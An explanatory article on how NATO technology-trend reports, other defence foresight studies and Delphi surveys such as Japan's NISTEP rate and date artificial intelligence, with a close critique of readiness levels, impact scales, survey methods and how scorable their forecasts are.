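# Artificial intelligence in long-range strategic technology assessments: expected timing, expected effects and track record

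## What long-range technology assessments are and how they date a technology

A strategic technology assessment is a report, usually for a government or a military alliance, that predicts which technologies will matter over the next 20 to 30 years and how. Most of the recent ones cover artificial intelligence (AI), along with fields such as quantum technology, biotechnology, space systems and hypersonic weapons. Some give every technology a maturity rating and a date, while others are long essays about the future with few dates.

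NATO has published a long-range technology assessment every two or three years since 2017. Its Science and Technology Organization draws on a network of about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts, and is required by its charter to advise allied leaders on emerging technologies and their effect on defence. *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) covered eight fields, and *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023) covered ten. NATO released the next edition, *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* (NATO Science & Technology Organization), on 9 April 2025. All three carry a notice that they do not represent the official position of NATO or of any member government.

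Other bodies publish similar work. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024) looks ahead to 2043 and gives the allies a shared baseline, since their national views of the future differ. The UK Ministry of Defence publishes a series called *Global Strategic Trends*, and the US National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, publishes one called *Global Trends*. In 2016 the US Army's research and technology office issued *Emerging Science and Technology Trends: 2016-2045*, a synthesis of forecasts that others had published.

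Commercial technology forecasts rarely reach beyond ten years. Kott (2019), then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, explains in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that defence ministries look further because a major weapon system takes about two decades to go from first concept to service, and the basic science before that takes another ten years or more. A ministry that starts on a new aircraft in 2026 can therefore expect it to enter service in the mid-2040s. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis Topics* (2023) similarly describes the alliance's main concept for future warfare as a 20-year vision.

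The dates can also affect which technologies get attention now. Most of the capability targets that NATO agrees with its members fall within six years. A paper from Wilton Park, the British foreign ministry's conference centre, looks ahead from the next planning cycle to 2035 and recommends giving priority to technologies that are already mature or likely to be by then. Under such a rule, a technology could lose priority if an expert expects it to mature in 2040 instead of 2030.

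### Forecasts, scenarios, horizon scans and trend statements

A forecast is a claim that a particular event will happen by a particular date. Kott and a co-author collected predictions about 2020, including one that some tank munitions would be laser-guided. That prediction is scorable, meaning that it is precise enough about the event and date for people with the right knowledge to judge later whether it was right. Many forecasts extend a past trend, and according to Eionet's *Foresight Dictionary*, forecasters often show the uncertainty as a band. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a Government Office for Science manual for British civil servants, warns that such forecasting models rely on a fixed view of how the world works, although the world changes over long periods.

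A scenario describes one possible future for use in planning, usually without giving its probability. Planners commonly take two important uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, and combine them to make four scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* gives an example in which the UK either leads or follows in innovation, and nations are either open or closed. At least three of the four scenarios will not happen, and that does not make the work a failure, but it is fair to criticise a set if the actual future resembles none of them.

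A horizon scan is a systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter later. The Government Office for Science suggests that each member of a team write up one find a week, usually on a single page, and that the group then sort the finds by likelihood and impact. NATO runs scans on single subjects, including AI, which take two to six months. A scan produces a list of things to watch, and an item may belong on the list even if it never becomes important.

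A trend statement gives a direction but no end point. For example, the NATO Science & Technology Organization expects competition between the dominant powers in AI and quantum technology to accelerate over the next 20 years. This statement includes no quantity or event, so it is very hard to imagine what could refute it.

One document often contains several of these, so readers have to work out which one each sentence belongs to. Reding and Eaton's has trend statements, dated ratings and short vignettes of imagined military uses, which they call conjecture cards. They write that foresight of this kind does not try to predict the future in detail. That disclaimer is reasonable for the vignettes but fits the dated ratings less well. Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends* (2025), a summary linked to the newest NATO edition, says more bluntly that the scientist's job is to give a best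 estimate of how long each capability will take to mature.

### How the assessments measure maturity

The most widely used tool is the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1 to 9 that the American space agency NASA devised. NATO's version still reflects that origin, because level 7 requires a demonstration in space.

| TRL | What engineers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles |
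| 2 | Formulated a concept or application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works |
| 4 | Validated components in a laboratory |
| 5 | Validated components in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a system prototype in its operating environment (originally space) |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it by test |
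| 9 | Proved the actual system in real missions |

Emerging technologies are usually rated between 1 and 5. The levels show how far a technology has developed but not how fast it will advance, since a technology can spend one year at level 4 or twenty. Reding and colleagues stress that it can also stall or drop out at any level because of cost, law, ethics or physical limits. The ratings are expert judgements. NATO's came from internal technology reviews, other published assessments and standard TRL calculators, and in 2023 also from a survey of the organisation's own network.

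The horizon date is the year or period in which the assessors expect a technology to be fully mature. Reding and colleagues tie full maturity to TRL 9, so a horizon date is a forecast of when the technology will reach the top of the scale. NATO can take a field off the list once it regards the field as mature, and it had done so with data by April 2025, according to Wilton Park. The 2025 edition uses the term more loosely. It charts the time to "full maturity" for each of its six trends, including the fragmentation of public trust, to which no readiness scale applies.

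The hype cycle, created by the research firm Gartner, tracks public attention to a technology through five phases. A breakthrough triggers interest, expectations climb to an inflated peak, disappointment follows, people slowly learn what the technology is good for, and mainstream use begins. Reding and Eaton used Gartner's charts and Google search data to place each technology in one of these phases, but admitted that determining its exact position on the curve is problematic. Three years later, Reding and colleagues dropped the rating because they judged that it gave NATO little information beyond what the TRL already provided.

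The last of the recurring instruments is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see how the group answered, and may then revise their answers. Anonymity is meant to stop rank and reputation from swaying the panel. It does not help if the organisers choose a narrow panel, and the Government Office for Science lists groupthink as the danger to watch for. Organisers use some Delphi surveys to identify the most important issues and others to estimate the year in which a development will occur.

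### The AI terms

Reding and Eaton define AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience or making predictions. Most AI in use when they wrote was narrow AI, built for one kind of task, like filtering spam or recognising faces. Much of it relied on deep learning, in which a network with many layers of simple computing units adjusts its connections as it processes examples. Reding and Eaton say the practical use of deep learning leapt in 2012 because of better algorithms and large public collections of training data. Language models are deep-learning systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. "Narrow" describes them poorly because they can answer questions, translate and write software.

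Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary between assessments, so a date for AGI means little without its definition. Reding and Eaton define it as "human-level generalised intelligent behaviour" but give no test for when it has been achieved. They thought AGI was unlikely within 20 years and might be unattainable.

### One entry, read closely

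Reding and Eaton's table on AI lists advanced algorithms at TRL 4 with a horizon of 2030. TRL 4 means that in early 2020 the new algorithms worked as components in a laboratory, but engineers had not yet validated them in realistic conditions. The 2030 horizon means that by then a complete system built on them will have been proven in real missions, a rise of five levels in ten years.

It is harder to tell exactly which technologies are expected to move up the levels. Reding and Eaton's "advanced algorithms" include machine learning and deep learning, adversarial AI (the study of how to fool AI systems), neuromorphic computing (which imitates the structure of the brain) and probabilistic computing (which is designed for uncertain or contradictory information). These were not all equally mature in 2020. Reding and Eaton write that machine-learning algorithms were already deeply embedded in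 modern technology, which is hard to reconcile with level 4 unless the rating refers only to newer methods. They also caution that the parts of a field may develop very differently from the whole.

The line also gives no probability. The year 2030 could be the date by which the raters felt almost certain, the date at which they saw even odds, or the earliest date they thought possible. The line doesn't specify a system, mission or country either, so one proven system in one army would be enough for TRL 9.

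The entry is loose enough that a defender can wait for events and then choose the reading that fits them. On the most generous reading, it is wrong only if, at the end of 2030, no armed force has proved in operations a system that uses any of these methods. Deep learning alone makes that almost impossible. On the strictest reading, all four lines of research have to be mature, so the forecast fails if even one of them, such as neuromorphic computing, is not. The date could also be too late. If the technology reached TRL 9 in 2024, the forecast was six years late, and a planner who trusted it prepared too slowly.

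A forecaster in 2020 could have closed most of these gaps with a single sentence, such as "There is a 70 per cent probability that by 31 December 2030 at least one NATO member will have used, in a military operation, an AI system that recommends courses of action to a commander." That might have been a poor forecast, but people could have checked whether it came true. A set procedure can also help. In the *Technology Assessment Framework* (2025) from TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research, assessors first settle the level of abstraction, the scope of the technology, its TRL and the time frame, because those choices determine the question the assessment answers.

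### Capability, adoption and two kinds of maturity

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests or tries it, and adoption is how far organisations and people use that capability. TRL 9 requires slightly more than capability, because the technology must have succeeded in real missions, but a technology can reach TRL 9 while very few organisations or people use it.

More companies were piloting AI than had adopted it in all seven countries on a chart that Reding and Eaton reproduce. In China 53 per cent of companies were piloting AI and 32 per cent had adopted it, compared with 29 and 22 per cent in the United States and 28 and 11 per cent in Japan. Reding and Eaton list further reasons for armed forces to be slow, including organisational culture, tolerance of risk, treaties, ethics and the supply of trained people. An assessment can be right about when a capability arrives but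 wrong about its effects, because the effects depend on use.

Similarly, a technology can be commercially available before it is mature enough for military use. A company can sell an AI product as soon as customers find it good enough. Before NATO relies on the same software for operational decisions, someone has to verify and accredit it, make sure that its advice complies with each nation's rules of engagement, and get it to work with the systems of allies who have different standards for data and testing. Commanders will also want to know why the system recommends what it does, and a vendor may refuse to explain in order to protect its intellectual property. Business drives most AI development, as Reding and Eaton note, so a product will often be on sale well before a defence ministry calls it mature. A 2030 horizon date in a NATO table can therefore be right even if shops were selling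 the technology in 2023. Scoring the date against the product launch alone would be a mistake, but so would using the military standard to excuse every late date.

### The main assessments

The assessments differ most in method. Apart from Delphi surveys, the main methods are collecting expert ratings, relying on analysts' narrative judgement, and combining forecasts made by others.

| Assessment | Publisher | Year | End date | Method |
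|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emerging Science and Technology Trends* | US Army research and technology office | 2016 | 2045 | Synthesis of published forecasts |
| *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* | US National Intelligence Council | 2017 | 2035 | Narrative judgement, scenarios |
| *Global Strategic Trends: The Future Starts Today* | UK Ministry of Defence | 2018 | 2050 | Narrative judgement, scenarios |
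| *Science & Technology Trends*, Reding and Eaton | NATO Science and Technology Organization | 2020 | 2040 | Expert ratings from workshops, technology reviews and literature |
| *Global Trends 2040* | US National Intelligence Council | 2021 | 2040 | Narrative judgement, scenarios |
| *Science & Technology Trends*, Reding and colleagues | NATO Science and Technology Organization | 2023 | 2043 | Expert ratings, with a survey and analysis of publications |
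| *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* | NATO Allied Command Transformation | 2024 | 2043 | Narrative judgement on drivers of change |
| *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055* | UK Ministry of Defence | 2024 | 2055 | Narrative judgement, scenarios |
| *Science and Technology Macro Trends* | NATO Science & Technology Organization | 2025 | 2045 | Expert surveys, workshops and document analysis, written up as six trends |

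## NATO's reports: experts rate each technology's maturity and impact

NATO's *Tech Trends Report 2017*, the first of the series, sorted twelve technologies by whether each would reach its peak of disruption in defence within six years, in six to 20 years, or after 20 years or more. NATO's defence planners use the same three periods. The report put AI in the last group, along with hypersonic vehicles, control of the electromagnetic spectrum and soldier systems such as powered exoskeletons. Drones, 3D printing, social media and predictive analytics were in the first.

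NATO defined AI that year as machines that can learn, reason, plan and act as well as people do, which is close to what later editions call AGI. It put software that finds patterns in large amounts of data, which most people would also call AI, under predictive analytics, with a date before 2023. A planner who read only the group headings would therefore have concluded that AI could wait until the late 2030s.

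Panels of NATO researchers keep "technology watch cards", short notes on developments that might change warfare. The panels updated their cards, and the organisation then grouped related cards into twelve trends, wrote a page on each trend and assigned the trend to a period. Experts reviewed every step. The AI page includes nearer dates than its heading suggests. In 15 to 20 years, according to the page, military units should have autonomous systems that they trust completely, and software agents should configure and protect networks. NATO's example of the state of the art was TrueNorth, an IBM chip that imitates the brain with a million artificial neurons. The language models that later came to dominate the field run on more conventional chips.

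NATO warned readers to use the periods with care, because a discovery could shorten 20 years to two, or an obstacle could do the reverse. Periods that might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction aren't much help to a planner.

### Where the ratings come from

By March 2020 Reding and Eaton had dropped the three groups. They divided eight fields into "technology focus areas" and rated each area for impact, public attention, readiness and horizon date. They drew on other foresight studies, workshops and watch cards current to February 2019.

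Reding and colleagues kept most of this approach for the 2023 edition but gathered much more material, including over 4,000 articles, books and reports and almost 100 watch cards. They also drew on a game, a survey of NATO's research network and a program that mines scientific publications.

The game took place online on 8 and 9 February 2021 and had more than 200 players from armed forces, ministries, universities and industry. The organisers put them in groups of eight to 14 and gave each group one of four scenarios, which together covered NATO's main tasks. The players then used cards describing 27 technologies to assess how each would affect the alliance's military capabilities. They could also write their own cards for technologies the organisers had missed. The 27 cards came from the 2020 report, so the game was better suited to exploring NATO's existing list than to questioning it.

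The survey ran from early September to early November 2022. About 400 of the network's roughly 5,000 members replied, a response rate of about 8 per cent, which Reding and colleagues consider average for this type of survey. Members rated only the fields they knew or cared about. This keeps out some uninformed guesses, but it probably also made people more likely to rate fields they were enthusiastic about.

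The charts of the answers show roughly how many people chose each rating. The scale for AI's impact runs to 120, so it must count people, not percentages, and the most common answer probably came from about 100 people. On the charts of horizon dates, the scale stops at 50 for quantum technology and at 35 for biotechnology, so some of NATO's horizon dates are based on the agreement of a few dozen people at most. The summary tables give only one band for each area, so readers can't tell from them whether the most common answer led narrowly or was nearly unanimous.

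The survey closed a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the AI ratings that NATO published in March 2023 reflect what defence researchers thought before chatbots became widely known.

The office of NATO's chief scientist built the publication-mining program, the Science & Technology Ecosystem Analysis Model (STEAM), with the alliance's communications agency. STEAM counts papers by topic, country and institution and picks out common keywords, drawing on more than seven million documents and 200 million abstracts. It counted 126,482 papers on AI published in 2018 and 265,911 in 2021. AI's share of all papers on NATO's emerging technologies rose from 7.9 to 14.2 per cent over the same period.

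These counts measure how much researchers write about a subject, not how mature it is. They also leave out work in languages other than English, which is a serious gap when comparing China with the United States. Reding and colleagues call the results "more indicative than definitive", but some of the keywords suggest that even this overstates their reliability. For counter-AI, which means attacking an enemy's AI and protecting one's own, the prominent keywords include "outbreak", "coronavirus" and "microbiome". The program seems to have misclassified many pandemic papers as counter-AI research. Counter-AI's share of publications tripled between 2018 and 2021, and some of that growth may come from these papers.

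These sources influence one another. The 2023 impact ratings rest mainly on the 2020 report and the survey, the cards for the game came from the 2020 report, and the panels that write the watch cards belong to the network that answered the survey. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among groups that worked separately.

The results also depend on who answers. Before the survey, the organisation asked each of its panels to name emergent and disruptive technologies. The panel on systems integration named general-purpose AI and the massive use of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The panel on vehicles named electric drive, renewable energy, energy management and single-stage launch to orbit, but not AI.

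### What "revolutionary" means

NATO rates impact on a three-level scale taken from a Brookings Institution study. Impact is moderate if a technology improves some defining characteristic of a military capability by 10 to 50 per cent, and high if the improvement is 50 to 100 per cent. It is revolutionary if the improvement exceeds 100 per cent, or if the technology does something that people had thought impractical or impossible. The characteristic can be speed, range, accuracy, lethality, survivability, cost, availability or dependability. Reding and Eaton describe the scale as "somewhat subjective and imprecise".

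The impact scale is less precise than its percentages suggest. Suppose that AI cuts the time a headquarters needs to draft a plan from ten hours to four. That change is a high impact if measured as a 60 per cent fall in time, but revolutionary if measured as a 150 per cent rise in speed. Gains in accuracy are limited, because a system that already identifies 60 per cent of targets correctly can never improve by more than 100 per cent. The clause about impossible tasks is even less precise, since almost any new technology does something that somebody once thought impractical.

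The results also suggest that the scale does little to distinguish between technologies. Of the 44 focus areas in the 2023 tables, which cover ten fields, 39 are rated high, five revolutionary and none moderate. Three of the five revolutionary ratings are in AI, for advanced AI, counter-AI and human-machine symbiosis (people and AI systems working as a closely coupled team). The other two are in biotechnology, for cognitive enhancement and, again, human-machine symbiosis.

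All five of these areas are also at TRL 3-4, the lowest readiness band in the tables. None of the 30 more mature areas, which include the practical applications of AI, is rated revolutionary. The most powerful technologies may happen to be the least developed. But experts may also find it easier to imagine a revolution from a technology when nobody has yet seen its limits in the field.

### The AI tables of 2020 and 2023

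Set side by side, the two editions seem to show experts becoming more pessimistic about advanced AI.

| Area | TRL, 2020 | Horizon, 2020 | TRL, 2023 | Horizon, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms (2020), advanced AI (2023) | 4 | 2030 | 3-4 | 2035 or later |
| Applied AI (2020), applications (2023) | 6 | 2030 | 5-6 | 2025-2030 |
| Human-machine symbiosis | 4 | 2035 | 3-4 | 2035 or later |
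| Counter-AI | not rated separately | not rated separately | 3-4 | 2030-2035 |

Most of the difference comes from how the 2023 survey asked its questions. It offered bands, while Reding and Eaton gave a single level and a single year. A technology that stayed at level 4 had to appear as 3-4, so a change from 4 to 3-4 is not necessarily a fall. Five of the six 2020 figures in the table lie inside the matching 2023 band. The exception is the horizon date for advanced AI, which moved from 2030 to 2035 or later.

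Even this change is hard to measure, because the last band on the form had no upper limit and there was no box for "never". A respondent who expected advanced AI in 2036 would have ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2080 or thought it impossible, so the delay could be five years or 50.

The date is most likely later because the category changed. In 2020 it included the study of how to fool AI systems. By 2023 that work had its own category, and Reding and colleagues described the rest as three waves. In the first wave, programmers wrote down experts' rules by hand. In the second, systems learned statistical patterns from data, as spam filters and face recognition do. The third wave is meant to combine learning with reasoning, so that a system can adapt to its context and explain what it does. Reding and colleagues describe it as a step towards general AI. A respondent who took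 "advanced AI" to mean the third wave had good reason to choose the latest date on the form.

However, the description also includes methods outside the third wave. Its list of critical research areas includes reinforcement learning and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but also linear regression, which statisticians have used since the nineteenth century. Anyone who had that list in mind should have chosen TRL 9, so the rating averages opinions about different things.

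The word "advanced" is also a problem, because people stop applying it to a method once the method works reliably and call it an application instead. The category therefore always contains whatever is not yet ready, and its horizon date can keep moving later even while the field makes rapid progress.

The new survey alone could have pushed the date back, for instance if a few hundred researchers were more cautious than the small group behind the 2020 ratings. But then the other AI dates should have moved back too, and the date for applications went from 2030 in the first edition to 2025-2030 in the second. The date for symbiosis doesn't help test this explanation, because 2035 was already at the edge of the open-ended band. A real change of opinion is also possible, given how much the 2023 text discusses the faults of existing systems, though the tables are poor evidence for it.

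### AI beside autonomy, quantum technology and biotechnology

In 2020 Reding and Eaton divided their eight fields into two groups. They judged that AI, autonomy, data, space and hypersonics were already disrupting military capabilities or would do so within five to ten years, and that quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials would need ten to 20 years. AI had moved from the slowest group to the fastest in under three years. The technology had advanced, but the definition of AI had also changed, from machines that match humans to machines that do particular tasks which normally need human intelligence.

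The survey of 2022 gave a more mixed picture, because respondents dated each area separately.

| Field | 2025-2030 | 2030-2035 | 2035 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Applications | Counter-AI | Advanced AI, human-machine symbiosis |
| Autonomy | Enhanced autonomous systems | Counter-autonomy, human-machine teaming | none |
| Quantum | none | Communications | Computing, sensors |
| Biotechnology | Bioinformatics | Genetic engineering, biomanufacturing, biosensors, physical and social enhancement | Cognitive enhancement, human-machine symbiosis |

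Quantum technology and most of biotechnology stayed roughly where the 2020 edition had put them, while AI technologies were spread across the whole range. AI applications were among the earlier technologies, but advanced AI had the same readiness band and horizon as quantum computing. This is surprising because by 2022 companies had been selling products based on deep learning for years, and nobody had a quantum computer useful for everyday work.

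The dates for AI and autonomy do not fit together well either. Reding and colleagues write that advances in AI, especially in deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, drive progress in autonomous systems. Yet in their tables, enhanced autonomous systems mature by 2030, while the advanced AI that is supposed to improve them takes until at least 2035. Both dates could be right if the autonomous systems of 2030 need only today's kind of AI, but it is more likely that nobody checked the dates against each other. Each respondent chose which fields to rate, so the group that dated autonomy was not the same as the group that dated AI.

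The same is true of pairing people with machines, which appears in the tables under AI, autonomy and biotechnology. Under autonomy it is called teaming, is rated high-impact and is expected to mature between 2030 and 2035. Under the other two it is called symbiosis, is rated revolutionary and is expected in 2035 or later. Symbiosis can mean a closer link, such as a brain implant, which would justify a later date. But the AI appendix uses the two terms almost interchangeably, so the different dates may have more to do with the wording and the people asked than with the technology.

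### AGI, a plateau and the next AI winter

In 2020, Reding and Eaton doubted that AGI would arrive within 20 years and saw signs that AI research was reaching a plateau. Their doubt about AGI is broadly consistent with the 2017 edition, which put machines that matched humans in the group with peak disruption after 2037. Reding and Eaton listed that idea separately as AGI and kept its date about as distant, but moved the rest of AI to an earlier date.

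The plateau is harder to reconcile with NATO's own figures. The number of AI papers rose by a third between 2019 and 2020 and by another third the year after. This does not refute the claim, because the number of publications can keep growing while results stagnate. A plateau in results would have to appear in the tests researchers use to compare systems.

In the 2023 edition, Reding and colleagues write that problems with current methods could lead "in 5-10 years" to an AI winter, a period in which progress, funding and interest fall after high expectations. They describe AI systems as brittle, which means that they fail when conditions differ from their training. Attackers can also corrupt the training data, and people often can't see why a system made a recommendation, so some trust it too much and others not at all. These faults become more obvious as more organisations use AI, and disappointment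 could follow.

The argument has precedent, since AI has gone through winters before, but the forecast is almost impossible to score. Reding and colleagues cite the 2020 edition for it, so the five to ten years could run from 2020, which would put the winter between 2025 and 2030, or from 2023, which would put it between 2028 and 2033. They say only that a winter could "potentially" come, and they do not specify what level of funding or progress would mark its start. They also expect breakthroughs in the four areas of their table to correct the underlying problems, which would presumably prevent a winter.

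The same appendix says that AI has "evolved rapidly and in surprising directions" since the last edition. An expert can see rapid progress and also expect a winter, because winters tend to follow booms. A defence ministry would still want to know whether to plan for a winter or for continued progress. If a winter is coming, it makes sense to wait for cheaper and more reliable systems, but if progress continues, waiting means falling behind.

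The 2023 report gives no date for AGI. The term appears among the keywords and on one of the cards describing imagined futures, where general AI has surpassed humanity's abilities. Two years later, the NATO Science & Technology Organization gave AGI one sentence, saying that "if" developers build it, it will affect research in even more revolutionary ways than generative AI, which produces text and images. NATO went from an explicit judgement about the next 20 years to no judgement, while the question became more pressing.

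### Six trends instead of technology tables

The 2025 edition dropped the public tables. Instead, the NATO Science & Technology Organization describes six "macro trends": new areas of competition, the race for AI and quantum superiority, the biotechnology revolution, the resource divide, the fragmentation of public trust, and growing dependence on technology. Each chapter covers the background, the implications, the current situation and the options for leaders. The authors used several surveys of the expert network, two 2024 workshops (one called Young Voices), and a partly AI-assisted review of national strategies and think-tank reports.

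One reason for the change is that the report is for senior leaders, few of whom need to distinguish TRL 4 from TRL 5. Another is that technologies tend to have their largest effects in combination, which a table with one row per technology cannot show. According to the NATO Science & Technology Organization, the most revolutionary effects of AI will come from its use with other technologies, such as autonomous vehicles or gene editing.

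Readers can no longer find a separate date for AI, because the report combines AI and quantum technology into one trend. A chart places each of the six trends by its expected impact, on a scale from 0 to 10, and by the time it will take to mature. The shared date describes neither technology well, since the NATO Science & Technology Organization itself calls AI "substantially more mature" than quantum technology. It notes that work in which AI played a central role had just won the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, while quantum technology has not come into wide use and quantum computing will probably need several more years.

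The text makes a few checkable forecasts, mostly about technologies other than AI. For example, the NATO Science & Technology Organization cites outside experts' forecast that reliable quantum computing will be available by 2029. It expects AI to improve command and control and give a more constant picture of the battlefield, but doesn't say when.

The pairing makes more sense as a statement about rivalry. The organisation pairs the two technologies because both will affect very many industries, their long-term effects are harder to predict than those of autonomy, and the United States and China are competing over both. Most of the evidence in the chapter is about who is ahead. The United States has 60 per cent of the top AI institutions, but between 2019 and 2023 China overtook it in highly cited papers in all five AI research areas that the United States had previously led, including machine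 learning and natural language processing. The focus has shifted from when AI will mature to who will have the best AI, and readers cannot work out the timing from evidence about who leads.

The NATO Science & Technology Organization also states that synthetic biology, the re-engineering of organisms, will drive the next revolutionary cycle of technology. It presents this as a continuation of its 2023 edition, but experts surveyed for that edition rated the impact of genetic engineering only as high, while they rated three areas of AI as revolutionary. The two views could be reconciled if AI is the current revolution and biology the one after it. The organization cites biology's widening range of uses, growing research budgets and the falling cost of reading DNA. These are plausible reasons to expect growth, but they do not show that biology will matter more than AI over the next 20 years,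 particularly since AI is already speeding up the design of proteins and drugs.

A second, classified volume contains recommendations on the science and technology that NATO needs for future warfare. It may still include ratings and dates for individual technologies, but readers without access to it have less to check in the 2025 report than in the 2023 one.

### Whether a readiness scale suits software

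In the 2023 edition, Reding and colleagues list text-to-image synthesis among the potentially disruptive applications of AI, a category they rate at TRL 5-6. Unless otherwise credited, the report's own pictures are stock images or were made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which turns written descriptions into images. Its developer released that version in December 2022, after NATO's survey had closed, and a NATO office was using it routinely by the time the report came out three months later.

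This illustrates one objection to readiness levels for AI. NASA designed the scale for hardware, where each step can take years, so a rating stays valid for a while. An AI developer may replace a model several times in one year. By the time a survey has closed, the authors have written up the results and the alliance has cleared them for release, the systems the experts had in mind are out of date. The watch cards go out of date less because the panels keep revising them, but the public reports come out only every two or three years.

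A second objection is that readiness depends on what people use the software for, so a single level for "AI applications" hides differences between uses. Unlike a jet engine, which has one main job, a language model can summarise supply reports, translate an intercepted message or suggest a target. It may be fully ready to summarise reports but dangerous when used to suggest targets.

An AI system's readiness can also fall after testing. The scale assumes that a technology that has passed a test in realistic conditions will keep working in those conditions, but an enemy can change them. An attacker can plant a hidden weakness in a freely available model before an army adopts it, or paint a vehicle so that image-recognition software no longer detects it. An update can also make a system fail at something the old version did well. Systems that keep learning after delivery are the hardest case,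 because the system in service is no longer the one the testers approved.

Defenders of the scale can reply that a slow rating suits military use because an army has to verify and accredit a model before relying on it. Reding and colleagues call trust the "Achilles heel of human-machine teaming" and describe testing and assurance as one of the hardest parts of putting AI into operation. They want NATO to agree on common procedures for this work before AI supports decisions in alliance operations. Armed forces also often lack the specialised data to train a model for their own purposes, and frequent releases of better commercial models do not in themselves shorten any of these delays.

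This reply justifies caution about any date for a fielded system, but it does not explain why advanced AI has the latest date in the AI table. If testing and integration were holding AI back, the delay should appear in applications, where a model has to work inside a real military system. Yet applications have the earliest date, 2025-2030. Advanced AI is mainly a category of research methods, and the respondents seem to have thought that the science itself would take until after 2035. The difficulty of accrediting software has little bearing on that.

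Reding and colleagues mention readiness levels for algorithms, for machine learning and for the people who have to operate a system, but they rate AI on the standard nine-step scale. The advantage is that a ministry can compare AI with hypersonic missiles or quantum sensors. It could still do so if NATO gave AI two ratings, one for what the best available models can do in tests and one for the military systems built on them. The first would need updating every few months, while the second could be updated with each new report.

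## Delphi surveys: experts name the year a technology will arrive

A Delphi survey has at least two rounds, whereas NATO asked each respondent only once in its 2022 survey. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, began developing the Delphi method in the late 1940s.

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) made the Delphi method widely known. They sent a series of questionnaires to experts on six subjects, from population growth to weapon systems, and asked about developments up to 50 years ahead. On automation, the experts estimated when automatic translation, household robots, automated interpretation of medical symptoms, and a machine that would understand a standard IQ test and score above 150 would arrive. Their median date for that machine was around 1990.

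Gordon and Helmer counted the machine as understanding the test if it could answer the printed questions. That makes the forecast easier to check than Reding and Eaton's judgement about AGI, because anyone can give a machine the test. It's less clear what a high score would show, since psychologists designed IQ tests to compare people with one another.

### How a panel arrives at a year

The organisers first write a topic, a short statement of something that might happen. Each expert then estimates when it will happen, without knowing who else is on the panel. The organisers work out the median (the middle answer when all the answers are put in order) and some measure of the spread, and send both back to the panel. In RAND's version, they also summarised the reasons behind the most extreme answers. The experts then answer again, either keeping or changing their first answer. In theory, this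 repeats until the answers stop changing, but large national surveys usually stop after two rounds.

One topic in Japan's 2015 survey was an AI that can referee sports. Suppose nine experts each named the year it would arrive. The answers below are invented.

| Case | Answers in order | Median | Range of the middle five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2026, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2045, never | 2032 | 2029 to 2038 |
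| Second round | 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2035, 2038, never | 2032 | 2030 to 2035 |
| A divided panel | 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, never, never, never, never | 2032 | 2030 to never |

Between the first and second rounds, the range of the middle five answers shrinks from nine years to five. The forecast looks more certain, although the experts' only new information about refereeing machines is what their colleagues think of them.

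The divided panel also has a median of 2032, but four of its nine members think that nobody will ever build the machine. A reader who sees only the median can't tell the two panels apart. If the organisers leave out the four "never" answers before calculating the median, it falls to 2030, and the panel seems more optimistic than it is.

The median is the year by which half the panel expects the event. Readers can easily mistake this for an even chance that the event will have happened by then, but all nine experts could be overconfident in the same direction.

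### Japan's survey of 836 topics

Japan has run a national survey of this kind about every five years since 1971, longer than any other country. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of the science ministry, now runs the survey. The government draws on the results for its five-year science plans, so topics that experts rate highly may later get more money.

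For the twelfth survey, eight panels, each with about 12 specialists, drew up a total of 836 topics in eight fields. Respondents could choose any topics, in any field (NISTEP, *Outline of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight*, 2024). NISTEP found respondents through more than 90 academic societies and other groups, a national database of researchers and its own network of experts. The first round ran in June and July 2024 and drew 6,073 people. Of these, 4,761 answered again in August and September (Japan's science ministry, *Research Support Based on the Designation of Important Technology Areas*, 2025). NISTEP analysed only the second-round answers.

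That is about 12 times as many respondents as NATO had, but they were spread over many more questions. If each person rated 20 topics, for example, the average topic would have about 114 answers, close to the number behind NATO's best-supported ratings.

The answer form had five-year bands up to 2055, then separate boxes for "2056 or later", "will not be realised" and "don't know". The "will not be realised" box was an improvement on NATO's form, which gave experts no way to say they thought a topic was impossible.

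### Two dates for each topic

NISTEP asks experts for two dates. The first is when the technology will be technically realised anywhere in the world, which can mean either that researchers see in the laboratory how to develop it or that it reaches its intended performance. The second is when it will be realised in society in Japan. This usually means that products or services based on the technology have become widespread, though for some topics it means that the country has set up the necessary laws or ethical rules.

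The two Japanese dates refer to different stages of development from NATO's horizon date, which refers to TRL 9. The technical date is when a technology's development is in sight in a laboratory, which might be TRL 3 or 4. The social date is when the technology is in widespread use in Japan, which goes beyond TRL 9. A technical date of 2030 is therefore a much weaker claim than a NATO horizon date of 2030, and a social date of 2030 is usually a stronger one.

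The gap between the two dates is the panel's estimate of how long adoption will take. *Research on Medium- and Long-term Science and Technology Forecasting* (2023), by the Institute for Future Engineering, which ran the second round for NISTEP, gives the results of the eleventh survey, from 2019. The technical dates clustered in 2026-2030 and the social dates in 2031-2035, so the experts expected a typical delay of about five years. This estimate covers 702 topics from every field, including materials, energy and construction as well as software, and is not specific to AI.

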